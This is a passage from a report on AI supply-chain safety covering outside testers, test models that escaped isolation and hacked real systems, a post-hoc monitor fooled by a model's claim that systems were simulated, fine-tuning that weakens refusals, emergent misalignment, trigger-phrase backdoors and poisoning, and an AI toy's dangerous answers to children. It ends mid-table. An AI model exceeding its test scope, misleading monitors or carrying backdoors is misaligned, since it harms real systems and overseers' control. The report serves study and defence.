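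The developers described their own part differently. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it also says that many factors contributed. This is a sensible rule for repairs, because a firm that waits to establish its share of the blame leaves the fault in place. In a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Senator Blunt Rochester's office nevertheless questioned Meta's own containment, monitoring and rules for testing models with weaker safeguards in a letter (2026). Those questions were justified because Meta itself decided to hand over a model capable of breaking into real systems, even though it delegated the test.

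### What Anthropic now asks of testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a list of practices. The table's right-hand column adds suggestions to Anthropic's list for how the other firm could confirm that each practice has been followed.

| Practice | Who carries it out | How the other firm could verify it |
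|---|---|---|
| Isolate the test from the internet and confirm this before every evaluation | The tester, by implication | The developer sees the result of a connection test or runs its own |
| Have the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision | The tester | The developer reads a record of the attempts |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | The tester | The developer asks for a working solution |
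| State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | The other firm compares the prompt with the actual set-up |
| Monitor every run and end it if the model exceeds its scope | The tester | The developer stages a harmless violation and sees whether anyone responds |
| Decide whether a test needs internet access | Developer and tester together | Both sign a record of the decision |

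Anthropic says someone should verify the isolation before each evaluation but doesn't specify who. The list is for outside partners, so it probably means the tester. But the July incidents happened because two firms had different ideas about the isolation, so it would be safer to name one person at each firm. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors, which could include checking the isolation itself.

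The rule also requires prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and would give the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated. Checking that a task is solvable removes another reason to cross those boundaries, since a model that can't reach its intended target may look for one elsewhere, much as impossible training tasks encourage cheating.

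Monitoring can fail if the monitor accepts the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts and found that its new live ones reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the systems were simulated. The result of a connection test doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

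In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had an incident after deliberately giving models internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the models could attack but didn't include rules for using the open internet. Models from two developers went beyond the exercise in 19 recorded events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests started, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. The fault at Irregular lasted months, so the comparison supports real-time monitoring, though the two sets of tests differed in other ways.

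AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

Governments have since published similar advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends letting agents reach only approved network addresses where possible, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The US practices are voluntary and are meant for organisations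 that train or evaluate models. Even if a developer and its tester both adopted them, they would still have to agree on who checks the connection.

### When outsiders get in through a vendor

Outsiders can also gain access to a model through a vendor. In April 2026 journalists reported that unauthorised people had used Claude Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, and said it was investigating the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* later treated the access as fact. The investigation is confirmed, but the number of people involved and what they did with the model are much less certain.

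If the report is right, the failure concerns safety as well as trade secrets. A developer that relaxes a model's safeguards for vetted users relies on keeping everyone else out. Every vendor with access must therefore control its accounts as strictly as the developer does, and the developer needs evidence that each vendor does so. Vetting a vendor's managers provides little evidence about whether former contractors can still use their accounts.

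The breach at Mercor, the data vendor that hired Katya, is better established. It began when attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. Mercor confirmed that it was affected. The company held material for several AI developers, so the breach put training data from all of them at risk. It is less clear how much of that data the attackers obtained. No one appears to have shown that they altered any data or that a model became less safe.

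The library was one step further from the developers than Mercor, and the developers had probably never chosen it. A developer can require a vendor to protect its data, but may not think to ask which free software the vendor uses or who checks the updates. A list of each vendor's software components would help the developer identify which vendors were exposed, though it wouldn't stop the attack.

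Sharing a vendor has less effect on developers' average losses than on the chance that they all suffer a breach at once. Suppose five developers each use a separate vendor with a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year. The chance that at least one developer suffers a breach is about 10 per cent, but a breach at all five is extremely unlikely. If they share one such vendor, each developer's risk is still 2 per cent, but there is now a 2 per cent chance of a breach at all five. In practice, the shared vendor may face a higher risk because a thief gains more by attacking it, but it can also spread the cost of better security over five customers.

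Attackers also target safety testers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and ran up substantial usage. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and it increased its spending on security. Its work for developers requires deep access, so weak security at METR could create security problems for a developer.

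### What outside testers add

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer that responded to these cases by doing all its testing itself would still have configuration errors. When Anthropic scanned recent internal tests, it found that models had made use of various faults in its own isolated environments, although none led to a breach of systems outside them. No published rates show whether in-house or outside environments have more faults.

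Outside testers also know things that developers don't. Anthropic says its partners provide more varied environments than it could build alone. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported pre-release tests by outsiders using their own methods. It also says joint work with the US and UK government institutes has led to practical improvements, including stronger safeguards against biological misuse and quicker repair of security flaws. Developers have an interest in presenting these partnerships favourably, but others can check whether a particular flaw was found and fixed.

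Independence is harder to establish because a developer usually controls what the tester sees and may control what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it. The announcement also reports that Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Two METR reviews from that autumn show how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had high access, but Anthropic redacted most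 of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Outside readers can see more of the reasoning in the first, shorter review and have to rely more on trust in METR for the second.

Irregular was independent of the three developers as a company, but its tests for all three shared a fault. If those tests had also contained a scoring error, the developers could have received the same wrong result and taken the agreement as confirmation. A second tester is more useful to a developer if it builds its own test environment.

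The January incident is the strongest argument for outside scrutiny. Anthropic's own review missed it, and the company found it only because it had agreed to show its transcripts to METR. The agreement was useful whether or not METR read them. Outside testers are therefore worth the added risk, as long as the developer checks the conditions it shares with them and gives them only the access the work requires.

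## Fine-tuning and deployment: whether safety survives a change of hands

Even a well-tested model can become less safe after release. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can undo some of the developer's safety training. Building a model into a product usually leaves the weights alone but changes who uses the model and what surrounds it.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless examples made both models more willing to help with harmful requests. Newer models have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight open chat models on five harmless public datasets. Most runs used only 1,600 examples. They then gave each fine-tuned model 288 harmful requests and had another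 language model judge the answers. Of the 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied at least ten percentage points more often than the model they came from.

The kind of data made a large difference. Three of the datasets contained general or coding instructions with helpful replies, and the other two contained maths word problems and medical exam questions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests. After the standard fine-tuning, it complied with 34 to 59 per cent if the data were instructions, but no more than 1.4 per cent if they were maths or medical questions. When asked how to rob a bank, one version trained on instructions started planning the robbery, while a version trained on maths still refused.

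Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the customer's examples:

−log p(answer | request)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the example's answer. The formula has no term that rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. If every example shows a request being answered straight away, training strengthens that habit.

A model that complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may only have stopped refusing them. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple formulas that predict from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. When applied to activity at the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless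 requests as well as they had before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful ones.

The change appeared a few steps later, just before the model starts its answer. Separation here means the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. In the models with weakened refusals, the distance typically shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes would leave about 0.41 of the original separation (0.53 ÷ 1.30), close to the measured median of 0.38. Models that kept their refusals retained 0.87 of their original separation.

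*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar explanation from the geometry of training. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover. Repairing a model may therefore not require teaching it again what is harmful. A company with the weights could also use a probe to screen requests. But a probe shows what information is present inside a model, not whether the model uses it, and these probes worked less well on requests from unfamiliar sources.

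A fine-tuner can't rely on choosing a safe kind of data. Fine-tuning on maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B. Repeating a run and changing only the random choices shifted the result by up to 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on a maths dataset that barely affected the model in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different tests and probably different training settings, so both results may be right.

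These experiments show that a developer's test results can stop applying to a model after brief, innocent customisation. But the models tested have 8 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the harmful requests in such tests are blunt, so the experiments don't show how much safety the largest commercial models would lose.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Refusing less is a fairly simple change, and testers know to look for it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger change, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people. Yet the fine-tuned model sometimes answered open questions unrelated to programming by saying that AI should enslave humans or by giving dangerous advice. It gave such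 answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, whereas the original model never did. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions.

Training on secure code didn't cause the problem, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer-security class. The code was identical in the second case, so the problem apparently arose because the assistant was harming a user who hadn't asked for flawed code. Training plausibly strengthened a general tendency to act against the user, which then appeared in other conversations. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments, a model rewarded for cheating on tasks also attacked simulated companies.

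Suppose a software company buys 6,000 coding examples from a vendor to fine-tune a model, and the vendor's contractors copied them from old, insecure programs. A reviewer who runs the code may find that all of it works. The fine-tuned model may also pass a retest that uses only harmful requests, since Betley and colleagues' model continued to refuse most of those. To find the problem, the company would have to ask open-ended questions unrelated to its product, which few customers would think to do.

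The researchers also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, it behaved almost normally, so a tester who didn't know about the phrase would have had little reason to worry.

### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

An expert could find the flaws in insecure code by reading the data, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that reading the data can't always reveal the problem. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student chose owls as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

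The researchers repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher in place of one with a harmless love of owls. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open questions. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. The signal therefore seems to be a pattern that affects only a model with nearly the same weights as the teacher, so a person reading the data would not find it.

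Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, show that the effect is also fragile. LoRA is a cheap and common method of fine-tuning that leaves an original block of weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are long, thin matrices, r is their width, and α controls the size of the addition. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a width of 16, the method trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that animal preferences passed to the student best at a middle width that differed between animals. The preferences faded when the addition was very narrow or very wide, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

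The trait also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, the researchers used a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT while training it on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, 13.0 per cent with an empty prompt and 0.9 per cent under a prompt that correctly identified it as Qwen.

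Because the conditions have to match, accidental transmission is less likely but also easier to miss. If a fine-tuner trains a model under one system prompt and an outside tester uses another, the tester may see nothing, and the trait could reappear in the product. Nief and colleagues mostly tested preferences for animals in small open models, so their results don't settle how misalignment spreads. OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so outsiders can't say whether LoRA explains the results for its models.

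### A few hundred poisoned documents

In the experiments so far, the unwanted behaviour came from fine-tuning data. Someone could also introduce it through pretraining data, by posting documents on public websites that developers are likely to collect data from. Many people assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

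In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to nonsense text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce nonsense after the phrase, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

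A random sample of the data would probably miss the few examples that plant a backdoor, just as it would miss a saboteur's few altered labels. Testing the finished model would probably miss the backdoor too if nobody knows the trigger, since the model behaves normally without it.

The planted behaviour was harmless nonsense, chosen because it is easy to measure. The experiment didn't establish whether 250 documents could make a much larger model do something dangerous, or whether the behaviour would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

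### How far a final test can go

The objection that a final test is enough looks strongest when the concern is that fine-tuning has made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Testing the model on a few hundred such requests will reveal a large drop in refusals, whatever caused it. Knowing every example in the fine-tuning data is less useful here, because two runs on the same data can differ widely, so a company can't predict the result from the data alone.

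Knowing a model's history can again suggest what to test when a behaviour appears only under certain conditions. A tester who hears that the coding examples came from an insecure source can ask the model questions beyond coding. One who knows which model generated a synthetic dataset can check whether that model and the student share an ancestor. Testers can do this without understanding how the trait passes through the data, but they need a truthful account of where the data came from and which prompt the fine-tuner used.

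Poisoned pretraining data is hard to handle with either approach. A developer with a list of a million websites would not know which 250 pages to distrust. It can limit who can add documents late in the process, remove suspicious repetition and use access to the weights to search for triggers, but it will have less assurance about poisoning than about refusals.

### Thinner documents in each generation

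Anyone who fine-tunes an open model can publish the result, and others can fine-tune that. Most of these models are on Hugging Face, where a model card is supposed to describe each model's training, uses and risks. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among the 1.86 million models on the site. One small family starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations.

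About two thirds of all the models had a card. On average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30 per cent of the derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text.

A child model's card can be shorter than its parent's without being worse. The parent may come from a large company with staff to write documents, and the child's card can link to the parent's instead of repeating it. But the safety tests described in the parent's card were run on the parent. If the child's card gives only a dataset name and a few training settings, a deployer has no evidence of how fine-tuning affected refusals and may assume the parent's results apply to the child.

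The child model also had a different licence in about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and the changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for instance, bans certain uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the terms as well, as a flow-down clause does. Yet when the licence changed between a Gemma model and its child, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some of these changes may be mistakes, but the next user still receives the wrong terms.

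Long families are a minority of actual use: *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that models that have been through at least two rounds of modification account for 7 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face. Neither study covers the private models that companies fine-tune for their own customers, which may have no public model card.

### What the developer and the deployer each know

A deployer that doesn't change the weights still makes decisions that affect safety, using different information from the developer's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes the firm that adapts a model from the professional user, such as a bank, that relies on the model's output. The table uses this distinction to compare what each usually knows.

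| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, what its safety tests found, common failures | Who will use the product, and with which instructions, filters and tools |
| Deployer | The intended users, the instructions it wrote, customers' complaints | Failures that the developer found but didn't publish, and why they happen |
| Professional user | Which decisions depend on the output, and what an error would cost | Weaknesses that either of the other two has found |

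The deployer is often the smaller and less technically able firm, but it adapts the model for the setting where harm can occur. It can test the model for its own users in ways the developer can't, but the developer can explain an odd result that the deployer would dismiss as a glitch.

Problems can also arise between components that different firms control. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report with her employer. Every component may have done what its maker intended. A test of the language model alone would show a sympathetic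 reply to a crisis, but not that the crisis classification was wrong. Neumann and Singh don't measure how common such cases are.

### Kumma, the talking teddy bear

A case from late 2025 shows how this division of knowledge works. Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. It sends a child's words to a language model and speaks the reply. The default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the owner could choose others through a web page.

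Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested Kumma and other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. With GPT-4o, the bear told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. It also discussed sexual subjects at length and introduced ideas that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Two other toys with stricter safeguards deflected most such questions, so safer AI toys were possible with the technology of the time.

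Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI about other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI replied that its usage policies require those companies to keep minors safe, that it offers tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use the tools. OpenAI also confirmed that it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models, which is hard to reconcile with their use in toys for young children.

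OpenAI suspended FoloToy after the report appeared on 13 November. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies. In a statement in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said the rules apply to every developer with access to its models. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit of all its products.

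Sales resumed before the end of the month. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reports that FoloToy described the audit as a "full week" of review and testing and said it had strengthened its filters and child-safety rules. The web page for choosing a model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's latest at the time. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o", so parents had no reliable way to tell which model a toy used.

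When PIRG tested AI toys again a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The retest is the best evidence that the repairs worked, because it comes from the group that found the fault. It doesn't show which repair was responsible, because FoloToy had changed its filters and apparently the model too.

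There is no public record of what FoloToy tested before it first sold the bear. It knew, or should have known, that a child would be holding the toy, and a tester could have asked it about knives in a few minutes. FoloToy therefore bears more of the responsibility than OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't consider its models suitable for young children, and it had chosen to let other companies decide how to protect those children. It announced the suspension only after outsiders had tested the bear.

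Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating people for it and preventing it. OpenAI's suspension could stop its own models from answering, and FoloToy's new filters could prevent further bad answers. Hopkins and colleagues also argue that AI supply chains lack the separate, replaceable parts that make faults easy to isolate. Kumma only partly fits that description, because FoloToy could replace the model quickly, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the fault lay in the model and how much in the instructions and filters around it.

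### Whether safety belongs to a model or to a use

A model may give the same instructions for lighting a match to an adult on a camping trip, for whom they are useful, and to a four-year-old, for whom they are dangerous. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued from examples like this that safety is not a property of a model. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail has no way to determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so on this view much of the work of preventing harm has to happen outside the model, where someone knows the context.

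Kumma supports the argument. No test of GPT-4o alone could have shown that the bear was safe, because its safety depended on who was listening and what FoloToy had added. For the same reason, a developer can't certify a model once for every purpose, just as a steel manufacturer can't certify every bridge made with its steel.

Some of a model's properties follow it from one use to another, just as steel has a strength that engineers can measure before anyone designs a bridge. A model that acts against its users' interests after training on insecure code, or one with a hidden trigger, is a worse starting point for a toy, a bank or a hospital. If the weights are public, there may be no deployer, only a person running the model who can remove any safeguards around it. For the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, the developer can't leave safety to the deployment context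 because it can't control who sets up that context.

A more defensible claim is that a product's safety depends on both the model and how it is used. The developer can provide evidence about behaviour that would be bad in almost any setting, while the deployer provides evidence about its own users. The deployer's evidence is needed because a result such as "refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests" depends on how "harmful" is defined, and few standard definitions cover answers that are dangerous only for certain users, such as telling a child where the knives are.

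### Keeping safeguards on the provider's servers

If customers fine-tune and run a model on the provider's computers, the provider can keep a separate filter that fine-tuning doesn't change. If a fine-tuned model complies with 40 per cent of harmful requests and the filter blocks nine in ten of the harmful answers, customers still receive harmful answers to 4 per cent of those requests. The provider can also watch for misuse across many customers, which it can't do once they run the model on their own computers.

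However, a general filter may pass an answer that is harmful only to a child, so the deployer has to tell the provider that its users are children or add a stricter filter of its own. Even if a filter stops 99 in every 100 inappropriate answers, a child who prompts 50 such answers has about a 39 per cent chance of hearing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In PIRG's 2026 tests, two toys did worse than this calculation suggests, because their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

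Fine-tuners can also use training methods that protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* reports that its method preserves safety much better than ordinary LoRA after training on maths problems. But the method can make the model less useful. In a related experiment with harmful training data, a model tuned with it got 63.5 per cent of maths answers right, compared with 72.5 per cent for ordinary LoRA. A customer who pays for better maths may not accept that loss, particularly if nobody has shown them how many refusals the method preserves.

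### Retesting after each change

The defence that takes the fewest resources is to repeat the safety tests whenever something changes. Cao and colleagues' check of 288 harmful requests, with answers capped at 128 tokens (pieces of words), produces fewer than 37,000 tokens per model, which takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning on the same data can give different results, the fine-tuner should test the exact version it intends to release, not an earlier run. The EU places new legal duties on those who modify a model beyond a set threshold, but a fine-tuning run of 1,600 examples can weaken refusals while falling far below it.

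The deployer's safety tests should cover more than refusals. The experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning suggest adding open-ended questions on unrelated subjects and running all the tests under the product's own system prompt. For a toy, the tests also need to include long conversations in a child's words. The deployer should repeat the tests when the developer replaces the underlying model, even if the new one is generally safer, because the old instructions and filters may interact with it differently. If a toy lets its owner choose between models, each one needs testing.

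The deployer then has to give the results to whoever relies on them. The maker of an open model could do this with a card that lists which of the parent model's tests they repeated and what changed. Writing "not retested" would be more useful than copying the parent's scores.

### Rules and their enforcement

Usage rules let a developer set conditions for products it will never see, but it has to find out when someone breaks them. In March 2026, PIRG tried to sign up for access to models from five companies. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an e-mail address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

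A question on a form prevents an honest toymaker from overlooking the rule, though it won't stop one that lies. It also gives the developer a reason to apply stricter filters from the first day, and makes it harder for either of them to plead ignorance.

Enforcement is harder when the developer can't identify its customers' products. In December 2025 PIRG found similar problems with a plastic bunny from another toymaker, Alilo. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo was using its models. A toymaker can access a model through a cloud company or another intermediary, and the developer may then see only the intermediary's account. Alilo told NBC News it was conducting a detailed review. The bunny failed again in 2026, and PIRG called any changes Alilo had made "insufficient".

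Suspension is also a weak threat if the deployer can switch suppliers. Kumma's owners could already choose a model from Mistral, so the bear might still have been able to talk without OpenAI's. FoloToy's decision to stop selling it was more effective, and bad publicity before the holidays was probably a major reason for that decision. Developers could make suspension more effective by asking to see test results before they restore access, and by publishing that they had done so.

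Retailers have some power too, and they can spot contradictory age labels without any access to the model. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show the toys are safe. Amazon answered that it requires sellers to follow the law, and eBay that it continually reviews its policies. Daily Voice reports that the groups had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, and that many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18.

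## Bills of materials: listing what went into a model

A company that knows a model's history has a better idea of what to test. One way to pass that history along the supply chain is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts of a program, and the G7 countries now recommend a version for AI.

### How a list speeds up a search

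Most programs contain parts written by other people, and those parts contain further parts. Suppose a contractor called Fernhill makes DoseHelper, an assistant that answers questions about medicines for a pharmacy chain's customers. The companies and products in this example are invented. A five-line SBOM for the software around the model might look like this:

| Component | Version | Producer | Included in |
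|---|---|---|---|
| DoseHelper | 2.1 | Fernhill | (the product itself) |
| ChatPane | 5.0 | Orrin Software | DoseHelper |
| ModelLink | 1.8 | ModelLink project | DoseHelper |
| QuickLog | 3.2 | QuickLog project | ModelLink |
| DateKit | 0.9 | DateKit project | QuickLog |

Fernhill chose ChatPane and ModelLink, but it may never have heard of QuickLog, which came with ModelLink. If someone discovers a security flaw in QuickLog 3.2, Fernhill can find that version in the list within seconds. The pharmacy chain can do the same if it has a copy of the list, even though QuickLog's makers are three steps up the supply chain and well beyond the pharmacy's accountability horizon.

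Without a list of components, searching for a flawed one can be very slow. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging library used in a vast number of programs. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that investigated the incident.

### From SolarWinds to the 2026 minimum elements

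US policy on SBOMs grew out of a different incident. In 2020 attackers inserted malicious code into Orion, a network-management product from the US company SolarWinds, while the company was building an update. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers, including government agencies. An SBOM would probably not have exposed the attack, because the code was hidden inside a component that belonged in Orion.

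In May 2021 a presidential order required the US telecommunications agency NTIA to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM), and NTIA published them that July. The White House budget office later directed agencies to collect attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. An attestation is a signed statement that a particular party made a component in a particular way. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the standard federal attestation form as a response to the SolarWinds attack and smaller ones.

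The budget office withdrew these instructions in January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but each now decides whether to use the form and whether to require SBOMs in its contracts.

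Other rules are stricter. US law has required an SBOM for many internet-connected medical devices since March 2023, and the FDA may refuse an application if the list is deficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documents.

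On 29 July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with two other US agencies and partners from 13 countries, replaced the 2021 minimum for software bills of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 data fields, ten of them new. One new field holds a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Another holds the signature of whoever wrote the bill of materials.

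Two other changes in the voluntary guidance matter for long supply chains. The 2021 version required only the top level of components, so Fernhill could have listed only ChatPane and ModelLink, whereas the new version covers every level. Authors should also mark whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. A buyer can negotiate for withheld information, but if the supplier doesn't know it, someone has to ask further up the chain.

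### How complete real lists are

CISA wants buyers to be able to rule out a flaw in a product when the flawed component isn't on the product's list. This works only if the list is complete. CISA considers today's tools good enough for buyers to expect accurate data, but it cites no study to support this.

Earlier tests of list-making tools were discouraging. In 2024 Yu and colleagues ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out components, and their lists for the same project differed. The researchers also found a way to hide a malicious component from the tools. A smaller study by Balliu and colleagues in 2023 compared six tools on complex Java projects and found similar accuracy problems. The tools may have improved since, but a buyer should ask how a supplier checked its list.

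Even a few omissions can greatly reduce how much the lists help a buyer. Suppose a company has 200 products, 40 of them contain a flawed library, and checking one by hand takes two hours. Without lists, finding all 40 takes 400 hours. If the lists omit the library from one in ten of the affected products, a search finds 36 almost immediately. To find the other four, the company still has to check the remaining 164 products by hand, which takes 328 hours. The lists let it begin most repairs on the first day, but they save only 18 per cent of the work of finding every affected product.

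Documents about AI models have larger gaps, as Laufer and colleagues found with the missing and partly automatic model cards on Hugging Face.

### The G7 list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. The document adds 50 optional elements, in seven clusters, to those of an ordinary software bill of materials.

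The metadata cluster records who wrote the list, when, and with what tool. System-level properties cover the whole product, including its components, intended use and how data flows between its parts. The models cluster records each model's origin, training and known weaknesses. Dataset properties include the source, content, sensitivity and licence of the data used at any point in a model's life. Infrastructure covers the software and hardware needed to run the system. Security properties include protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities. The last cluster, key performance indicators, has one element for security measurements and one for operational matters such as uptime.

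To see what this would tell a buyer, suppose Fernhill made DoseHelper's model by fine-tuning an open model on 20,000 ranked answers. It bought the rankings from a vendor called Tallis, which subcontracted the work to a firm called Quayside. Quayside's raters had ten minutes per task and a guideline that didn't cover children's doses. Fernhill then trained the model further in environments bought from another firm. In these environments, a second language model graded the DoseHelper model's answers against a checklist.

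| Cluster and number of elements | What Fernhill could enter | What the pharmacy chain still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Fernhill wrote and signed the list on 3 November | Whether the entries are true |
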